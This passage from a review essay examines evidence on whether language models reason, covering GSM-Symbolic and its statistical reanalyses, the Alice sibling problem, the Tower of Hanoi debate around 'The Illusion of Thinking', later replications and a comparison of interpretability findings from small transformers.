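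In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their models from scratch in a controlled environment, but they assert that "the principles uncovered are extensible to large-scale pre-trained models". Their link to everyday reasoning is mostly an analogy. Google's Gemini once explained correctly why 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal one. The researchers see the same pattern in their small model, which got the first steps right and the answer wrong. The small model probably erred because a rotation followed every initial shift in its training data, but nobody has shown that Gemini's mistake arose in a similar way.

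## School problems with changed names and numbers

Zhao and colleagues had to extend their results from small networks to the language models people use. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested such models directly, on real school problems with new names and numbers. Most scores fell, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models do not genuinely reason. Later analyses found that chance and harder arithmetic could account for much of the fall. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the problems lowered scores by far more than chance could explain, but some of those sentences may have been ambiguous.

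### From a school problem to a template

The researchers, most of them at Apple, picked 100 test questions at random from the GSM8K collection. They turned each question into a template by marking which names and numbers could change and what conditions the numbers had to meet (for example, that the answer is a whole number). A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test, or 5,000 questions in total.

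In one of the original questions, someone has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The task is to find the number of bouncy balls. A variant might read, "Omar has 40 building blocks, 25 stuffed animals, 60 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 235 toys in total. How many bouncy balls does he have?" The table shows the original and two invented variants that fit the template's ranges.

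| Version | Other toys | Total | Bouncy balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 31 + 8 + 9 = 48 | 62 | 62 − 48 = 14 |
| First variant | 40 + 25 + 60 = 125 | 235 | 235 − 125 = 110 |
| Second variant | 72 + 18 + 37 = 127 | 290 | 290 − 127 = 163 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the number of clauses in a question. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second extra clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

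Each question in the last set contains an added sentence that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

### The scores of 2024

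The researchers tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Every prompt included eight worked examples. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
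| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

All of these models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Scores generally stayed close to the original ones when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. Even in 2024, the strongest models' scores barely changed with new names and numbers, and o1-preview also did well on the problems with extra clauses.

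Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. In their abstract, they hypothesize that scores fall because "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe the models' reasoning as fragile and possibly "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

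### How much of the fall is chance

A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of how often a model would solve questions of that kind. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalyzed the published scores as such estimates. They first assumed that a model solves each question independently with the same probability $p$. The number of correct answers out of $n$ then has variance $np(1-p)$.

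Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with this score:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p = 0.9$, $n = 100$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The numerator is 0.919 ± 0.062 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. If the same model averaged 85% on the new questions, its score on the original ones might have been slightly high by chance.

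Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it noteworthy that scores varied among the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. But chance alone would produce at least that much variation. For a model that averages 79.1%, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the observed one was 3.0. The standard deviation expected from chance is probably smaller than 4.1 because templates differ in difficulty. A model that nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others will have less variable scores than one with a 79% chance of solving each question. Chance also explains why scores varied more when questions had more clauses, since $p(1-p)$ grows as accuracy falls toward 50%.

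Average scores on the new questions were lower for 22 of the 25 models, but Ivanova and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for only four. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse, and Llama3-8b did better. The results for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b are doubtful because the paper lists the same score on the new questions for the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model (74.6% for Llama3-8b and 25.6% for Gemma-7b), which looks like a copying error. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

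In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will solve it whatever the names are, so an ideal reasoner's score would not vary when only names change. Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard, since it sometimes failed on renamed versions of questions it had solved. This is good evidence that the model was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it was not reasoning, because people who understand a method also make slips.

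### Whether the new numbers were harder

The toy template cannot reproduce the question it came from, because its totals start at 100 and its bouncy balls at 85, while the original numbers were 62 and 14. To estimate the effect of the larger numbers, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right in 82.1% of the template's variants, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original ones. That difference of 4.5 points is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template, and the other 99 may differ.

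Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and judged it minor. They checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. At these rates, the chance of getting every calculation right in a four-calculation solution would be about two points lower on the new questions. The model's score fell by eight points, so arithmetic errors probably explain only part of the drop.

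Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that accounts for each template's difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change when tested individually, more than Ivanova and colleagues found, perhaps because Ivanova and colleagues' test ignored the link between a question and its variants. But the numbers in the new questions tended to be larger, and correcting for this left only four of the eight changes significant.

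Długosz and colleagues also had these eight models write Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The change was then no longer significant for seven of them, and for the eighth, Phi-3.5-mini, it was barely significant with one of two program formats. This does not prove that arithmetic was the cause, because asking for a program also changes the form of the answer. The evidence that arithmetic was the cause is strongest for Phi-2, whose drop persisted through two rewordings of the worked examples but disappeared when it wrote programs. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were less sensitive to large numbers, and their drops appeared only with the original prompt format. Długosz and colleagues suspect that these two models had relied on patterns from their training data.

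### Irrelevant or ambiguous sentences

Chance cannot explain the effect of the irrelevant sentences, which made all 25 models do significantly worse. Ivanova and colleagues consider this the most interesting result in the paper. Some of the mistakes are also hard to excuse. When one question gave current prices, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices.

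Apple did not release these questions, so nobody else can check how many of them were this clear. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a substitute set from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant sentence for each of 945 questions, and another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each sentence was irrelevant. It approved only 117. In one rejected sentence, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total.

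*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set, the drop was about as large as in the original study. On the 117 approved questions, it was between zero and two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since GPT-4o was also in the original study, progress since 2024 cannot be the main reason for the smaller drop.

The post concludes that the models reasonably judged that the extra information mattered. This explanation fits the basketball question but not Liam's shopping. The approved sentences may also have been the easiest to ignore, and a sample of 117 could miss a drop of a few points. A second model approved 36% of the same sentences, compared with 12% for the first, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with its selection too. At the least, a fair version of this test needs people to confirm that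 each added sentence leaves the answer unchanged.

### Three explanations for a drop

A model might score lower on new versions of old questions because it memorized the old ones, because the new ones are harder, or because it cannot reason. GSM-Symbolic alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could test whether the changed questions are harder by drawing the new numbers from the same range as the old ones and giving the models a calculator. If the drop in accuracy disappeared, the added difficulty would explain it. If the drop remained, they could then add newly written problems of equal difficulty. A model that had memorized the old questions should do equally well on the variants and the new problems, but better on the old questions.

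GPT-4o scored 94.9% on 5,000 newly generated questions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot reason at all, because memorized answers would not have helped. But it could have memorized the steps and applied them to new numbers. To rule this out, the new problems would have to require new combinations of steps. A model with no general method should fail on many of these, even when the arithmetic is easy. It might also solve one variant of a problem and fail on another that needs the same steps.

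### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, looked for this last pattern with a very short problem. They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is also his sister. The numbers never exceed seven.

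GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The researchers ran each version 60 times, so chance would typically shift a score by six points or less. Difficulty with the arithmetic or with family relations is also an unlikely cause, because the models did well on every version when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer.

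This is better evidence of a failure to generalize than GSM-Symbolic provides, but it comes from a few versions of closely related problems. The models also sometimes reasoned correctly from start to finish, so Nezhurina and colleagues describe the models' reasoning ability as fragile rather than absent. Their language was stronger in the 2024 preprint, *Alice in Wonderland*, which had "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in its subtitle. The title of the version published in January 2026 mentions only "generalization deficits".

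The study also shows how memorization can hide a weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the problem became public and solved nearly every version of it. It did much worse on a similar problem about Alice and Bob that the researchers had not yet released. The researchers reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem. Training on the published problem could therefore explain Claude's result, but the experiment doesn't prove that it does.

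Reasoning models did better but were still uneven. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 0.3%, despite scoring 94.3% on MATH-500, a collection of much harder problems. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged over 70% across three versions of the problem and varied little, although they may have seen similar questions in training. On a version about two overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% with one number and above 80% with another. Each variant was only certain to have had at least 30 trials. With 30 trials each, chance could produce a gap that large between the best and worst of six variants.

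The newest of the study's main models, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. Długosz and colleagues retested only models from the original GSM-Symbolic study, so the test in the LessWrong post is the only one of these to include a model from 2026. Its result for Claude Opus 4.6 gives no sign that clearly irrelevant sentences still cause large drops, but it does not show whether current models still perform unevenly on Alice's family.

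## Tower of Hanoi and the claimed collapse of reasoning models

Several of the Apple researchers who had changed the names and numbers in school problems then turned to puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle reached a certain size, and the researchers suggested that such models may be running into fundamental barriers. Critics attributed the failures to the test. Later experiments have mostly reproduced the failures on large puzzles, but they have given much less support to the idea of fundamental barriers.

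### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles instead of competition mathematics because they wanted problems that the models were unlikely to have memorized. They had noticed that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better in 2025. One explanation is that the models' training text included the 2024 questions.

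| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty cell | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
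| Blocks world | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one | grows roughly in step with N |

*The Illusion of Thinking* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. It analyzed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move. Unnecessary moves were allowed, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

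On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude's thinking mode was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight.

The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they became shorter again, most clearly in o3-mini. The models were still well below their output limits, so Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign of a built-in limit on how well extra computation can help.

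"The Illusion of Thinking" also tests models with a recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, which the paper describes as surprising because following a procedure should take less computation than finding one. The result is less surprising if the models already knew this very common algorithm and were failing to carry it out. The result was similar for checker jumping, but the algorithm supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so this test doesn't isolate the ability to follow steps.

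"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests in its conclusion that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The list of limitations directly afterwards describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The first statement is about the limits of a whole class of models in reasoning generally, while the evidence comes from a handful of models and four puzzles.

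Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, calling the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". He saw it as support for his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that we invented computers to do such work reliably. His narrower conclusion that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms follows from the results. But his forecast that models like Claude or o3 have only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence does not follow, because a system that can write and run a program does not need to execute the algorithm's steps itself.

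### The arithmetic of long answers

To move a tower of N disks, one moves the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then the largest disk, then the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2^N − 1. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a flawless answer is

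$$p^{\,2^N-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from 97% with five disks to 2% with twelve, even though it is no worse at single moves. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that Shojaee and colleagues never compared their results with a baseline of constant accuracy per move.

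By the same arithmetic, the scores of a model that follows the right algorithm and occasionally slips would also fall abruptly, which weakens the common inference that an abrupt fall is a sign of pattern matching. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), who extended the study to nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, make this inference and assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually. But they also use the same formula to explain why Tower of Hanoi scores should drop sharply.

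However, a constant error rate does not fit the published results. One more disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate it should roughly square the chance of success. Marcus reads the charts as showing Claude below 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. If Claude's true success rate with seven disks was 75%, its rate with eight should have been about 56%. With 25 answers, chance could not explain a result close to zero if the true rate was 56%.

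The positions of the first errors are also evidence against a constant error rate per move. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came at around move 100 of 1,023, and with twelve, it sometimes came before move 50. If a model made one error per thousand moves, the first errors in its failed eight-disk answers would be spread almost evenly over all 255 moves. If a model usually gets through all 127 moves with seven disks but goes wrong at move 40 with eight, it must be doing something differently.

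Failures on river crossing are even harder to explain by the length of the answer. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, yet most models failed at that size, and the first error could come as early as the fourth crossing. If errors at each step were independent, a model would have to get about one step in four wrong for its success rate over 11 steps to fall to 5%. In one chain of thought about two pairs, Claude said a rule had been broken even though both agents were still on the other bank, so some of the trouble was in applying the rule.

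### Errors that become more likely

If the error rate is not constant, something must make errors more likely in longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving models the knowledge and the plan that a long task required, so that they only had to carry out the plan. It reports that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Models made more mistakes when the text already contained their earlier ones, and this happened in larger models too. Writing a chain of thought reduced the effect. Earlier mistakes can explain why an answer gets worse after the first wrong move, but not why the first wrong move comes so soon, unless the chain of thought already contained mistakes.

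In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) kept the number of disks at ten and varied only how many moves the model had to write. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not help, and they gave the model an explicit rule: write the move number in binary and find the rightmost 1, whose position identifies the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all showed the same collapse as the number of moves increased.

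Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors did not fit their data well. They propose that attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens, that the resulting errors build up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the accuracy over $c$ moves is

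$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Because $c$ is squared, accuracy stays close to 1 for a while and then drops quickly. A model that got 75% of 127-move answers right would get 29% of 255-move answers right, about half the accuracy expected if errors were independent. A larger $q$ makes the drop steeper.

They take the good fit as evidence that small errors accumulate and that reasoning does not fail. The fit is impressive for a formula with two parameters, but the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt forced the model to use a particular method. They inferred the cause from accuracy alone, without examining the models' attention, so other mechanisms might produce a similar curve. They also treat executing a known procedure as separate from reasoning, whereas Shojaee and colleagues count it as part of reasoning, and more data on Tower of Hanoi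 won't settle that disagreement.

### Output limits and abbreviated answers

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days of the study. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. Any model would therefore fail the thirteen-disk puzzle in the required format.

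Shojaee and colleagues removed all Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks from their revised paper. They also pointed out that the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the answer has only roughly 100 to 200 moves. Their reply is convincing, since even 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most collapses happened well before the token limit.

Lawsen also argues that the models cut long answers short. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could explain why the chains of thought became shorter on larger puzzles. It might also explain the early errors, if a model that stops working through the moves then writes a careless list. Finding out how often this happened would require reading the failed answers and counting those that skipped the work. Abbreviation can't explain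 the failures on river crossing, where the whole answer takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also noticed that the instructions for blocks world were to find the shortest solution, even though the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer includes that instruction.

### River crossings with no solution

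Lawsen's most damaging finding was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people, but the original study included them and scored every answer as a failure.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that six or more pairs require a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. This understates the problem, because the original puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible to solve. But they are right that the correction doesn't change their main result, because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

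Lawsen suggests that models received zero for correctly recognizing that the larger puzzles were impossible. But an answer of "impossible" is weak evidence that a model recognized this. When Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini river-crossing puzzles and no tools, it sometimes called solvable ones "logically impossible".

### Sampling and the test at temperature zero

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it has many chances to make an unlucky choice in a long answer. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token.

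Shojaee and colleagues repeated the puzzles with DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still collapsed. It failed Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and blocks world with four blocks, though under normal sampling it had solved 18.2% and 44.1% respectively. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and may even help the model.

The test does rule out the simplest version of the criticism, in which the most probable move is always right and errors come only from random sampling. But it does not weaken the argument about accumulated errors, because the most probable token can itself be wrong. The comparison is also less informative than it looks, because there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, and at temperature zero a model should give essentially the same answer every time. If a model succeeds on 18.2% of random attempts, its most probable answer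 will often be wrong.

Khan and colleagues also criticize the lack of confidence intervals. By the formula used above for school problems, 20 correct answers out of 25 are compatible with a true success rate from 61% to 91%, so small differences between models on medium-sized puzzles could be due to chance. The collapse itself is too large to be due to chance, since zero out of 25 is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%.

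### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures.

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer let GPT-4o and o4-mini run programs on river-crossing puzzles. Both models solved puzzles with up to five pairs. With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and presented an invalid solution. The o4-mini model also started with a flawed plan, but it detected the failure in its own simulation and switched to a method that worked.

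Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, not the ability to get answers. They compare tool use to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one shows little understanding. This last point answers Lawsen's test well, because a program for Tower of Hanoi is a common beginner's exercise. It is weaker against the 20-pair example, in which o4-mini had to detect that its plan had failed and find a better one. Still, a single success is weak evidence of how reliably it can do this.

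The exchange narrows what can be concluded from the study. A model's failure to write out 255 moves is evidence about its ability to carry out a long, exact procedure without tools. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can analyze a problem, since the same model may be able to choose a suitable method and let a computer carry it out.

### Replications and later models

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to eight disks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. The collapse recurred even though no answer reached the length limit. They then had the non-reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek make one move at a time and showed them the new position after each, so that the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. This made performance worse. The models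 often looped, returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once. They also did not try the reasoning versions in this setup, so they cannot say whether a chain of thought would have broken the loops.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, had more success by splitting the work into separate requests. Each request gave the model only the winning strategy and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. Asking several times and taking the most common answer makes such errors manageable. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues (2025) with a breakthrough on Tower of Hanoi using a similar method, in a paper whose title describes a million-step task with zero errors.

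In checker jumping, most steps were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help on those steps, because the same wrong answer keeps winning. On the hardest steps, the typical error was in copying out the board. o4-mini tended to leave one checker out of a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Because the models had been told the strategy, these errors support the view that execution is a separate bottleneck, at least for this puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move.

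Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard steps by having the models predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combining the predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers of each color and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models in the original study had failed with four of each color, which takes 24 moves. The comparison favors the newer model because it had the strategy and an outside program to organize the work, and it used about 44 million tokens for each 17-checker solution.

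Utsho and colleagues tested newer models without such help, on puzzles sorted into broad levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable on river crossing at levels where the other models often failed, and GPT-5 Pro lasted longest on checker jumping. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro was among the models that collapsed. In this study, collapse means giving no complete, readable solution within the token budget, so the result does not distinguish a wrong plan from an unfinished answer.

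Newer models thus reach larger sizes on some puzzles, and no single model is best at all of them. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, now have successors. Small gains in reliability should also matter more than they appear to. Under the simple formula, going from 99.9% to 99.99% per move raises the longest answer that a model can complete half the time from about 700 moves to about 7,000, although in Tower of Hanoi this adds only three or four disks.

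### Proofs from 2026

If current approaches had hit a fundamental barrier to general reasoning in 2025, language models should have stayed bad at problems whose solutions nobody could have taught them. Research mathematics is a good test because an open problem has no published answer to memorize.

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

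Two proofs are enough to refute a claim that such systems cannot reason beyond what they have memorized. Arguing that the models of 2026 differ in some important way from those of 2025 does not save the original conclusion, because a barrier that disappeared within about a year of further development was not fundamental in any useful sense.

The proofs do not contradict the puzzle measurements. A research proof mainly requires finding an argument, and its author can repair a faulty step before publishing it. Tower of Hanoi requires almost no discovery once the algorithm is known, but the models Shojaee and colleagues tested had to write hundreds of moves in a single answer without one mistake. A model could therefore be excellent at finding proofs and unreliable at writing out long sequences of moves.

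## What separates the conclusions that carried over from those that did not

The eight cases differ in what researchers claimed, which models they studied and how far they extended the result.

| Case | Kind of claim | Source setting | Target setting | Main difference | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Mechanism | One-layer transformer, sums modulo 113 | Language models, ordinary sums | One task against general text | Periodic number features carried over; no agreed algorithm |
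| In-context learning | Mechanism | Two-layer attention-only models; small regression networks | Language models learning from examples | Copying or regression against language tasks | Induction heads exist but matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models; gradient descent unconfirmed |
| Tree search | Existence, mechanism | Six-layer transformer, 16-node trees | Language models making deductions | One kind of search against varied problems | Similar order of steps on short problems; no repeated lookup shown |
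| Brackets | Mechanism | Two-layer transformers, short strings | The same networks on new strings; language models | Deeper or longer strings; real code | Simplified explanations fit new data less well |
| Synthetic school mathematics | Existence, then mechanism | 12-layer transformer, generated problems | Language models solving word problems | Fixed templates against natural text | Much larger models struggled with two-hop questions |
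| Letter shifting | Limit | 68,000-parameter transformer, two operations | Chain of thought in general | Very narrow training data | Small transformers with more varied training generalized |
| Changed school problems | Limit | 25 language models, 100 templates | Reasoning in language models | Few questions, larger numbers | Chance and arithmetic explain much of the fall |
| Tower of Hanoi | Limit | A handful of models, four puzzles | Reasoning models in general | Long exact answers against discovery | Collapse recurred; proofs from 2026 refute a fundamental barrier |

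The eight cases show some patterns, and the exceptions help explain those patterns. But eight cases are too few to estimate how often conclusions carry over, especially since several of the cases became well known because people disputed them.

### Existence claims and limit claims

Every claim that a transformer can learn a particular skill held up. This is unsurprising, because once a transformer has found paths through trees, no later experiment can change that. Later work can only test whether language models do the same, and those results are mixed. The network trained on synthetic school mathematics could plan long solutions, yet much larger models trained on ordinary text struggled with two-hop questions. The small network showed that a transformer can learn to plan, but it was a poor guide to what language models had learned.

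The broad claims about limits carried over less well. In two of the three cases, researchers read too much into the task, treating mistakes in a long list of moves, or lower scores on harder sums, as evidence about reasoning in general. Small model size was not the problem in those two cases, because the researchers had tested language models directly. Most of the measurements held up. Other teams reproduced the Tower of Hanoi collapse, and two pretrained models also failed at letter shifting after narrow fine-tuning.

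One claim about limits has fared better. Saparov and colleagues doubted that larger transformers would learn to search much further, and this has held up for answers given without written steps. The architecture also gives a reason to expect such a limit, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a fixed amount of work before producing a token. No comparable reason supported the claim that chain of thought in general is a mirage.

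### Parts of mechanisms and whole algorithms

Researchers have found periodic number features and induction heads in large language models, but they have not confirmed that these models use the clock algorithm or gradient descent on the prompt. We would expect some of this difference from logic alone, because a claim about an algorithm includes claims about its parts as well as a claim about how they work together, so it can be wrong in more ways.

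A part may also carry over because it is useful in both settings. Ordinary text is full of repeated sequences, so a head that continues them is useful in almost any language model. The cause is less obvious with numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition and found that the tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens, determined whether periodic features emerged. When a number takes up several tokens, the model must compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles form. This is close to the task of the original one-layer network. When each number is a single token, several methods work, and whether circles appear depends unpredictably on the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters. The same feature can therefore arise for different reasons, and finding it in a language model doesn't show which algorithm uses it.

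*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the data cause a model component to form. Researchers added synthetic text, modelled on the training data that promote induction heads, to the training of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, and induction heads formed faster in all four. For the largest model, text derived from the smallest model worked better than text derived from the largest model itself. The paper calls this effect "scale-invariant", which is a strong term for a result from models with at most 160 million parameters.

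Whether a component has carried over can depend on the test. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the heads in GPT-J with the largest effect on learning from examples attend mostly to the example answers, much as induction heads would, but that several of them do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Those heads would count as induction heads if judged by their attention to example answers, but not by the test Olsson and colleagues used.

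Some parts don't carry over even between copies of the same small network. Wen and colleagues' bracket models, for example, developed very different attention patterns when trained from different starting weights.

### Variety in the training data

The diversity of the training data explains more of the outcomes than model size does. In both the letter-shifting and the search experiments, small transformers failed after narrow or unbalanced training and succeeded after more varied training.

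But the training data has to vary in the right way. Training on many bracket depths helped models handle depths left out of training, but helped much less with longer chains of steps. BERT still relied on superficial cues after training on a large number of random logic problems. In both cases, the number of examples poorly predicted how well the model would handle a particular kind of new problem.

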